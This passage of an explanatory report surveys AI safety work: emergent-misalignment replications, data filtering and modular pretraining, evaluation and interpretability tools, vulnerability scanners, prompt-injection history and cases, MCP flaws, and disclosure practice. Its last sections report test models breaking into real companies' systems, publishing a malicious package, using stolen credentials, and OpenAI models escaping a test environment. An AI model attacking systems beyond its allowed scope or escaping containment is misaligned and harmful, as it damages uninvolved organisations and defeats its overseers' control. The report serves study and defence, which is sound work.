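| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline probably comes from fine-tuning in general.

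Costa and Vicente also asked the models to play 100 different characters and fill in a questionnaire about morals. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as shifting it towards a nasty character. Their analysis of Qwen3's internals fits this idea, but it used only one training run for each type of code.

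Other replications have gone less well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently, mostly at the largest sizes, and a study by Dickson that found misalignment rates well under 1%. Yet *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models across 13 datasets. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but newer models were not always safer across all eight.

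The quick repair is in some doubt as well. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples also seemed to repair misaligned models almost at once, but much of the effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. OpenAI used different data, so this does not refute its result, but it is a reason to check the length of the examples before trusting a repair.

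Emergent misalignment does occur in some models, but how often depends on the model, the dataset, the questions and the definition of a misaligned answer. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used a stricter definition of misalignment than Betley's team and did not count a mere wish for more power. Open-weight models have been essential for working this out, because researchers can run the same experiment on a dozen of them at different sizes.

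### Changing what a model learns in the first place

If bad characters come from a model's original training data, better data might prevent the problem. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and documents about misbehaving AI raised them. The effect shrank after later training but did not disappear.

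However, it did not protect against emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, models trained on each of the four data mixtures that Tice and colleagues tried still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

Removing knowledge from models has worked better than shaping their character. *Deep Ignorance*, a data-filtering project by EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether a model that never read about dangerous biology would stay ignorant of it even if someone later tried to teach it. The researchers used a Llama model to list technical terms from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then judge which of the rest were harmless. Filtering this way took less than 1% of the computing power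 used for training. For most of the training data, though, the researchers were stricter and dropped every document with two or more terms.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and they showed no loss of general knowledge.

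The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. People can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning, such as a business adapting a model to its own documents, quickly undid the main rival safeguard in the study, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

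The researchers acknowledge several limits. Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms, and anyone equipped to run a hundred could run more. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good training data, since a relatively harmless research dataset of this kind cost more than $200,000 to make. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Combining filtering with another safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences withstood the strongest combined attack. The models were also small and weak for their size. The team also published a failed attempt to go further by teaching the models false biology.

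In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, compare its result with other filtering attempts. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge, but it does not work well for simple tendencies like rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn without specialised facts. They cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the details of the filter probably matter a great deal. The *Deep Ignorance* filter also removed many harmless documents.

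*Deep Ignorance* cost more than a volunteer collective could pay. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the graphics processors that EleutherAI used to develop the filters, the tampering tests ran on a British academic computing cluster, and a Cambridge fellowship partly supported one of the two lead researchers. The team could not have done the project with only a closed model or someone else's finished weights. It released its models and code for others to study, but not the documents it had filtered out.

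### Models with removable parts

With filtering, a company has to train a separate model for each combination of knowledge it wants to offer. For example, a vaccine laboratory may need a model that knows virology, while the general public does not. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get all of these combinations from one training run. Eight of the eleven researchers work at AE Studio and two at Anthropic.

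Their method adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject, alongside a large core that is always on. If x is what enters a layer, the output is:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the training software reaches a virology text, it switches on the virology module and always updates that module, but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. On general text, the software updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one. To remove a subject after training, the developer switches off or deletes its module.

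The researchers scored a model's performance on a subject by how much of a normal model's training is needed to match it. A score of 1 means the model does as well as a normal model trained on everything, and 0.6 means it does as well as that model did 60% of the way through training. In a first experiment on children's stories sorted by topic, the topics the model was meant to keep scored 0.95, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. One removed topic scored 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering.

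They then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The method roughly matched filtering with a fifth of the training compute. It did much better than filtering when only half the training data had labels. Models then scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering, because a filter lets unlabelled virology papers through and the whole model learns from them. With modules, the knowledge in unlabelled papers still tended to collect in the matching module.

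The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more thorough as models grew. Frontier models are far larger, though, and the researchers did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. They do not know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Their test of whether someone could restore a removed subject used about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is weak evidence of how the method would hold up against a determined attacker. Some subjects may also be impossible to separate, since defending a computer network and attacking one require much of the same knowledge.

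With this method, a company with a closed model could switch on the virology module only for approved laboratories, and a developer publishing weights could delete the module first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentioned the research in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, though his company has an interest in its own project. Anthropic also provided computing power for the experiments with larger models. AE Studio's researchers didn't need access to Claude or any other finished model, because the modules have to be in place from the start of training.

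## Which safety tools come from outside the big labs, and how do they work?

Researchers need software to run experiments like those on emergent misalignment. They use it to ask many models the same questions in the same way, record what happens inside a model as it runs, and check finished products for flaws. Developers outside the big labs wrote some of the most widely used software for each of these tasks. Labs and governments now use it, add to it, and in a few cases own it.

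### Evaluation software

A language model can word a right answer in many ways, which makes automatic marking difficult. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the best automatic judges of whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, the very thing researchers are trying to test. Many tests avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions. Biderman and colleagues develop EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software that runs these and other tests on a wide range of models.

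In the usual multiple-choice method the model doesn't write anything. The harness attaches each possible answer to the question in turn and runs the model on the combined text. It then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the answer's tokens, which is the fine-tuning loss with the sign reversed:

score = log p(first token | question) + log p(second token | question, first token) + …

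The answer with the highest score, meaning the one closest to zero, counts as the model's choice.

Every extra token adds another negative number, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Suppose a test asks why people should never mix bleach and ammonia, and offers two answers. With invented but plausible probabilities, the scores come out like this:

| Answer | Probability of each token | Score | Length in bytes | Score per byte |
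|---|---|---|---|---|
| It smells | 0.4, 0.05 | −3.91 | 9 | −0.43 |
| It makes a toxic gas | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | −4.93 | 20 | −0.25 |

On the raw score, the model picks "It smells". Dividing each score by the answer's length makes "It makes a toxic gas" the winner. (In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark.)

The harness divides by the number of bytes. Dividing by the number of tokens would also work here, and OpenAI did this for most of its GPT-3 tests, but models split text into tokens differently. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that two models could therefore give every text the same probability and still get different scores per token. The harness reports accuracy both with and without the correction, so readers need to know which one a paper quotes.

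Another common format lists the answers as A, B, C and D and compares only the probabilities of the four letters. Answer length no longer affects the score, but the model has to be able to handle the format. Biderman and colleagues tried both formats on ARC, a set of school science questions. On the harder questions, switching to letters raised Mistral-7B from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B from 40.2% to 25.9%, about the score expected from guessing. On the easier questions, the same switch lowered EleutherAI's own GPT-NeoX-20B from 72.4% to 26.5%. A test for dangerous knowledge could likewise miss what a model knows and make it look safe.

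Choices like these are the main reason for sharing software. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three versions of the same knowledge test and found that they gave very different scores and even ranked the models differently. Two groups that use the same version of the harness with the same settings at least ask their models the same thing. By default, the harness also estimates how much a score might change with a different sample of questions. This matters for small tests such as HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, because a narrow lead may be luck.

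Developers can also game a shared standard. Hugging Face used EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness to score open models for its public leaderboard, and some developers fine-tuned their models to match the leaderboard's question format, which raised their scores without improving the models.

The harness works less well on closed models. Many companies' interfaces hide the probabilities, so testers must have the model write an answer and then use software to extract the choice, which adds another source of error. Large test suites are expensive to run through a paid interface, especially for independent researchers. When outsiders have no access at all, the only scores are the developer's own, which Biderman and colleagues criticize.

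EleutherAI still maintains the harness. According to its package page, EleutherAI's *lm-eval*, hundreds of papers have used it and dozens of organisations use it internally, including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere. NVIDIA's product documentation page, *lm-evaluation-harness*, confirms NVIDIA's use by listing versions of the tests that its own research team uses. In the release notes for May 2026, EleutherAI (2026) credits individual contributors with repairing a French test that looked for a missing data field and correcting errors in how the software handled Arabic.

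### Tools for looking inside models

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers record these numbers, change them and see what happens to the output. TransformerLens is a popular free library for doing this. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022 after leaving Anthropic, where he had used better tools than the public had. Bryce Meyer later took over its maintenance.

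In a typical experiment, a researcher runs a model on two sentences that differ in one fact, such as the name of a city, then copies the activations of one layer from the first run into the second. If the model's answer switches to match the first sentence, that layer carries the information. TransformerLens runs these experiments on its own rebuilt versions of common open-weight models, while nnsight, from a group at Northeastern University, works on a model's original code. nnsight users can also send experiments to the National Deep Inference Fabric, which the same group runs with money from the US National Science Foundation.

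Activations are hard to read because a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated subjects. A model has to represent far more subjects than it has activations in a layer, so it represents each one as a combination of them. The sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that OpenAI used to examine GPT-4o, tries to undo this mixing. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

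f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. In the classic version, training lowers this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations x̂. The second penalises using many or large features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Training also keeps the decoder's directions at a fixed length, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking every feature and lengthening those directions to compensate.

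Imagine a model with only two activations, x₁ and x₂, that has to represent three subjects: French, law and poison. Suppose the encoder has learned these formulas, with negative results set to zero:

French = x₁ − x₂

law = x₂ − 1.5x₁

poison = 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 5

| Text | Activations | French | Law | Poison | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A French menu | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
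| A contract | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| A warning about poison | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |

The decoder has a direction for each feature: (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for law and (0.6, 0.8) for poison. For the warning about poison, it multiplies 2 by (0.6, 0.8) and recovers the original activations, (1.2, 1.6). French at 1.2 plus law at 1.6 would rebuild them equally well, but their values add up to 2.8 instead of 2. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.28 for that mixture and 0.20 for the single poison feature, so training favours the single feature.

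Real sparse autoencoders have thousands or millions of features and never rebuild the activations perfectly. The features come without names, so researchers or a language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and choose a label, which may be wrong. Neuronpedia, a website founded by the engineer Johnny Lin, shows features next to these texts so that anyone can check the labels. SAELens, which Joseph Bloom first developed, is free software for training sparse autoencoders and loading ones that other people have trained. Bloom later joined the UK's AI Security Institute to work on similar methods.

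Small groups can train autoencoders for small models, but covering every layer of a larger one takes a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind did this for its open-weight Gemma 2 models and published the results in 2024 as Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders. François and colleagues expect Gemma Scope to benefit safety research in the long term. Google put the features on Neuronpedia instead of building its own site. In 2025, Anthropic also used Neuronpedia for the public display when it released tools for tracing how a model reaches an answer.

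The value of sparse autoencoders themselves is less certain. They helped OpenAI find the "toxic persona", but Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simpler techniques were better at spotting harmful requests, and it cut back its research on sparse autoencoders.

### Scanners for flaws

A scanner sends many test inputs to a model or application and reports which ones produced a bad response. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their scanner, *garak*, to Nmap, a program that security staff use to map a computer network by sending signals and analysing the replies. They wanted to spare testers from rebuilding attacks from the code published with research papers, because that code rarely runs elsewhere without a lot of work.

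In a garak run, probes send test inputs to a generator, which is anything that produces text, such as a downloaded model or a company's chatbot. Each probe tests for one kind of weakness, and a run can include thousands of inputs. Optional "buffs" vary the inputs, for example by paraphrasing them. Detectors then check the responses, and garak writes a full log, a shorter list of apparent failures and a summary page with the worst results first. Users can send the results to the AI Vulnerability Database, a nonprofit archive, or group them by published lists of risks.

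One of garak's checks looks for software packages that the model has invented. The probe asks for help with programming, and the detector searches the public repositories for every package the model names. An invented package is a security problem because an attacker could register the name and upload malware under it, which programmers might then install on the model's advice.

Promptfoo has similar parts but focuses more on testing a particular application than a bare model. A developer writes a configuration file that lists the prompts, the models to test, the test cases and the "assertions", which are the conditions a good answer must meet. Promptfoo can then rerun the tests whenever someone changes the application's code. It can also generate its own attacks.

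The detectors are the weakest part of these tools. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu ran garak and three other scanners against four models, with about 5,000 test inputs in all. They then judged more than 1,000 of the responses by hand and compared their verdicts with the scanners'. In the worst case, a garak detector was wrong 37% of the time. Microsoft's PyRIT, which uses a language model as the judge, was the most reliable of the four.

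These errors have several causes. Many of garak's detectors search for telltale words, so they can mistake a refusal that repeats such a word for a successful attack, or miss a harmful answer that avoids it. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such a detector recognises one known problem and does not generalise to new ones. Language-model judges handle unusual wording better but make other mistakes. Some alarms are false only in context. A detailed description of a wound is a fault in a children's tutor but not in a tool for surgeons, and a scanner cannot tell the two cases apart without information about the application's purpose.

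When real failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If a scanner sends 1,000 inputs to an application that fails on 20 of them, and its detector wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 responses, the report will contain 49 false alarms and at most 20 real failures, all of which someone has to read.

Detector errors also make it hard to tell which scanner has the best attacks. Garak had the highest attack success rates in the Fujitsu study, from about 20% to nearly 70% depending on the attack type, but those rates came from garak's own detectors. The study used versions from late 2024, and all of these tools have changed a lot since.

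### Who owns the tools now

Promptfoo began as one developer's evening and weekend project, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. The company he co-founded grew to 23 people and raised more than $23 million, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives a reported valuation of $86 million. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, announced the sale to OpenAI in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* and said more than 350,000 developers had used the tool. OpenAI (2026) began winding down its own testing product, Evals, in June 2026 and recommended Promptfoo to its customers. It also warned them to check any language-model judge before relying on it.

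Garak moved in a similar direction. Its lead developer, Leon Derczynski, had ties to universities in Copenhagen and Washington state, and the tool now belongs to NVIDIA. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison of published facts that did not test the tools, gives the position on 9 November:

| Tool | Owner | Licence | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 25 October 2026 |
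| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 16 October 2026 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 4 September 2026 |
| Giskard | Giskard, a startup | Apache 2.0 | 25 October 2026 |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 7 November 2026 |

Larger companies have been buying commercial testing firms too. The security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and the software company Anaconda announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026. CrowdStrike, another security company, agreed to buy Dreadnode in November 2026, but the deal had not closed by November 9. OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*.

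OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo creates a conflict of interest, because companies use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting many providers. The licence gives users a stronger guarantee, since anyone may copy the code and develop it independently if OpenAI neglects it. A copy would still need people to maintain it, and most of those who know the code best now work for OpenAI.

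Outsiders also build on tools that labs and governments give away. The UK government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework for testing models and agents, in 2024, and METR moved its evaluations onto it. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect and published it in 2025. Petri has one model hold long conversations with the model under test, in invented situations with simulated tools. Another model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. With this software, a small nonprofit can run an audit in an afternoon.

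Labs don't release everything, though. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI used an in-house attacker, GPT-Red, to strengthen GPT-5.6 against prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), and that the company considers GPT-Red too effective to publish. Security specialists have argued for decades over whether to publish such tools. François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA as describing a general consensus that published security tools help defenders more than attackers, who often get hold of them anyway. CISA was drawing on experience with ordinary software, and it is not clear that the same holds for an automated attacker that works on many companies' models at once.

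### What the Columbia Convening found missing

In November 2024, Columbia University and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, brought together more than 45 specialists in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. François and colleagues report its findings, which include a map of existing safety tools and the gaps between them.

The worst gaps were in child safety. The group found no open benchmark for checking whether a model produces sexual material involving children. The few datasets it found were only in English, and one of the most relevant required its owner's approval to access. Many places outlaw possession of the images, so researchers can't freely share test material. Existing filters mostly compare images with a database of known ones, so they miss new images, including those AI has just made. Using these filters often requires permission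 too. The widely used PhotoDNA, for example, requires Microsoft's.

For other harmful content, part of the problem was that there were too many benchmarks, and they sorted harms into different categories, so anyone who wanted to combine two datasets had to relabel the data. Most tests consisted of single questions with no follow-up, a limitation that Petri and newer scanners have since partly addressed. Filters mainly covered English text in chatbots. The group identified few tools for monitoring a model after its release, when new kinds of misuse appear.

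These gaps most affect people who build with open-weight models. Closed models usually come with some filters, but developers who download weights have to choose, connect and maintain separate tools that often don't work together. Casper and colleagues find that research on safeguards designed for open-weight models is still limited.

After the meeting, Columbia and Mozilla helped launch ROOST, a project that builds and maintains free safety software. François and colleagues also caution against judging the field by the number of tools it produces. They cite a review of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which found that many relied on faulty or discredited measures.

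## How do outsiders find flaws in deployed AI systems, and how reliable is their work?

When a scanner reports a possible flaw, someone still has to check that it is real, find the cause, persuade the maker to fix it and decide when to tell the public. Security researchers developed a routine for these steps with ordinary software, and people who test AI systems have borrowed it, though it suits some AI flaws much better than others.

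### From suspicion to fix

The routine works best when the fault is in ordinary code. One example involves Amazon's AWS API MCP Server, a program that lets an AI assistant manage a customer's account on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. The program uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting assistants to other software. Researchers at Varonis Threat Labs, part of a data security company, found a way around a setting that controls how the assistant's commands can use files on the user's computer.

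A researcher who suspects such a flaw first reproduces it from a known starting point. The same input to the same version of an ordinary program nearly always gives the same result, so a short list of steps lets anyone confirm the problem. The researcher then removes everything that makes no difference until only the cause is left. Here, the cause was that the file restriction didn't cover one of the routes a command could take.

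Next the researcher judges the flaw's severity, usually on a scale from 0 to 10 based on how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it could do. People often disagree about severity. AWS labelled the flaw important in its bulletin, *CVE-2026-4270* (2026). The security company Snyk rated it medium in *Improper Protection of Alternate Path Affecting awslabs.aws-api-mcp-server package* (2026), and listed a forecast of a 0.02% chance that anyone would exploit it in the near future.

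Researchers normally tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish after a fix or an agreed delay, often 90 days. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. AWS published its bulletin on CVE-2026-4270 on 16 March 2026, and users could remove the flaw by upgrading to version 1.3.9. The CVE number comes from a public list that numbers each known vulnerability so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

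Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to reproduce, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. If a flaw appears in a fraction p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous drug dose in 2% of its answers to a particular question. A tester who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing the mistake, and needs about 150 tries for a 95% chance. An engineer at the company who tries the question ten times will probably see nothing wrong and may dismiss the report. A useful report therefore includes the number of tries and failures, along with the model's version and settings.

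Outsiders often can't isolate the cause of a flaw because they can't see a chatbot's hidden instructions and filters. The flaw may also affect several companies. Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, and some weaknesses that researchers find in open-weight models carry over to closed ones. Companies also share hardware. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported in October on a weakness in the hardware that runs major AI models. A researcher with a finding like this may have to contact many companies, and no single company can announce that the problem is over.

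The company cannot fix a flaw in a model's weights by correcting a faulty line of code. It can train the model to refuse, add a filter or restrict what the model can do, but these measures often make a flaw rarer without removing it. Testers can only check the repair statistically. If the repaired chatbot answers the drug question correctly 100 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

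### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads, has gone longer without a clean fix than almost any other AI flaw. The startup Preamble reported the problem privately to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, Riley Goodside publicly posted examples of text that made GPT-3 ignore its developer's instructions, and the independent developer Simon Willison named the flaw after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

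In February 2023 Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and their colleagues in Germany described indirect prompt injection, a more dangerous version of the attack. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the model reads them while doing a task for someone else. Prompt injection had until then mostly been something users did to a chatbot, but the indirect version let an outsider use the chatbot against its user.

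Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page it reads as one stream of tokens. Training can make the model prioritize some parts of the stream, but nobody has found a way to guarantee that it always will.

Major products have had this flaw. *The Trifecta* describes three vulnerabilities that the security company Tenable found in Google's Gemini assistant, in its cloud tool, personalised search and browsing tool. An attacker could have used them to steal users' saved information and location. Google fixed all three after Tenable reported them. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case as 2025-09-30-dafa, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025). The startup Aim Security reported a comparable flaw in Microsoft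 365 Copilot, CVE-2025-32711, which Microsoft fixed in 2025. Both companies closed particular routes to private data, but their models can still mistake data for instructions.

### What Alt Security found

An assistant connected to many other programs gives attackers more targets, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has made such connections common. In November 2026, the startup Alt Security announced that it had found dozens of flaws in software built on the protocol, according to Matthews's *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (2026).

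One flaw was in the same AWS server that Varonis had examined. In a test account, Alt Security's researchers bypassed some of the server's authentication checks and carried out operations without permission. AWS confirmed the flaw on 27 October, advised users to upgrade and thanked Yuval Elbar, one of the researchers. Three other flaws were in a tool that lets assistants work with stored software projects, and could have exposed source code and login details. Another, in the open-source platform Ruflo, could have exposed private networks. The danger of most of these flaws depended on how a company had set up the software.

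By 25 November, developers had released fixes for the five vulnerabilities that Alt Security had made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately remained unfixed. The researchers did not report any breach of Anthropic's own systems. Alt Security's co-founder, Noa Hen, said that the flaws came mainly from the way developers had built on MCP and not from the protocol itself, which Anthropic had handed to a foundation in December 2025. The phrase "Security flaws in Anthropic tech" therefore overstates how far the findings concern Anthropic's own technology.

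Anthropic's own example code may have spread some mistakes, though. Cyata, another security company, found vulnerabilities in an MCP server that Anthropic published as an example for other developers. *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, from the IT news site Petri (unrelated to Anthropic's testing tool of the same name), warns that many other servers may have copied the flaws. Updating Anthropic's server would not fix those copies.

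Outsiders cannot check Alt Security's total because most of the flaws are still unpublished, and security firms benefit from alarming numbers. AWS's confirmation is good evidence that at least part of the work is sound. The researchers used an AI tool called Peter to search for flaws, and Elbar said the search took three days. Developers need far longer to fix the flaws such tools find, and hackers have similar tools, so a flaw that waits months for a fix may not stay secret. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using an AI-powered hacking tool called ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August.

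### False reports

AI tools also make it easy to report flaws that don't exist. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 he wrote that about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless AI-written text, and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. False reports can look convincing because a language model can invent a plausible attack based on a false description of the code.

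Three or four members of curl's small, mostly volunteer security team each spent at least half an hour on every report, and sometimes much longer. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 to 40 hours for every real vulnerability. Only a fifth of the reports were AI-written, so human reporters caused much of the waste too. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove one reason for sending bad reports.

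People who use AI to look for flaws reply that the trouble comes from reporters who do not check their results. Stenberg's own experience supports them. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of problems he had found with AI tools, and the project made about 50 fixes as a result, mostly for ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the share of false reports may have fallen. Even accurate reports can overwhelm a small project, because somebody has to read and act on them.

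### How Irregular's tests reached real companies

Outside testers can waste time with false reports, and they can harm uninvolved people if they run a test badly. AI labs hire Irregular, a startup with about 50 employees and offices in Israel and the United States, to test how well their unreleased models can hack. It mostly uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The labs switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do without them.

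In 2026, several of these exercises ran on machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. In one exercise, Irregular had also given the fictional target company a name that matched a real website's. Models from four labs then broke into real systems.

| Lab | When it happened | How the lab learned of it | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, then three more incidents between April and July | Its own review, on 23–24 July; it found the January incident in August | 30 July; September for the January incident |
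| OpenAI | Not published | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | Irregular says it told all the relevant labs in late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

The most serious case in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the matching name in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached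 the third.

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a basic weakness in a real website with the same name as the target. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Google's Gemini guessed passwords at one company and, at two others, used credentials it had found in public, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Google says that in each case Gemini stopped when it recognised that the target was real, and that it did no damage.

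Nobody has published a full list of victims. Adding up the labs' figures could count some companies twice, because several labs' models targeted the same badly protected website.

These incidents were separate from the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and then attacked the model-sharing site. OpenAI and Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, both say so. Irregular's environment, by contrast, was already open to the internet. The only connection is that OpenAI's announcement of the breach on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records.

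That check uncovered the whole problem. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI. Constantin (2026) writes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four labs, but it was Anthropic that told Irregular. Models had been reaching the internet from Irregular's tests since January at the latest, and Irregular, which was responsible for monitoring them, had not noticed.

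The public waited longest to hear about Gemini. Google informed the affected companies but felt the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them only when The Wall Street Journal reported them, about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. When Martin asked Irregular on 7 August whether any other customers had had the same problem, its spokesperson declined to answer, though Irregular later said it had already told Google by then.

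### Who was responsible for what

Irregular ran the network and chose the target's name. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that staff had not configured the isolation controls for these tests, and cited time pressure. Customers typically expect results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it normally checks whether an invented name belongs to a real business, but missed this business because its website was not widely known.

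The labs were responsible for other parts of the failure. Anthropic wrote the instructions that told Claude it had no internet access, and did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. It acknowledges that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and watched the logs more closely. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures, and that tests of this kind usually did have internet access. *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (Globes, 2026) reports that Irregular accepted part of the blame but also pointed to how its customers had set up their software. In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment, monitoring and process for approving tests with reduced guardrails.

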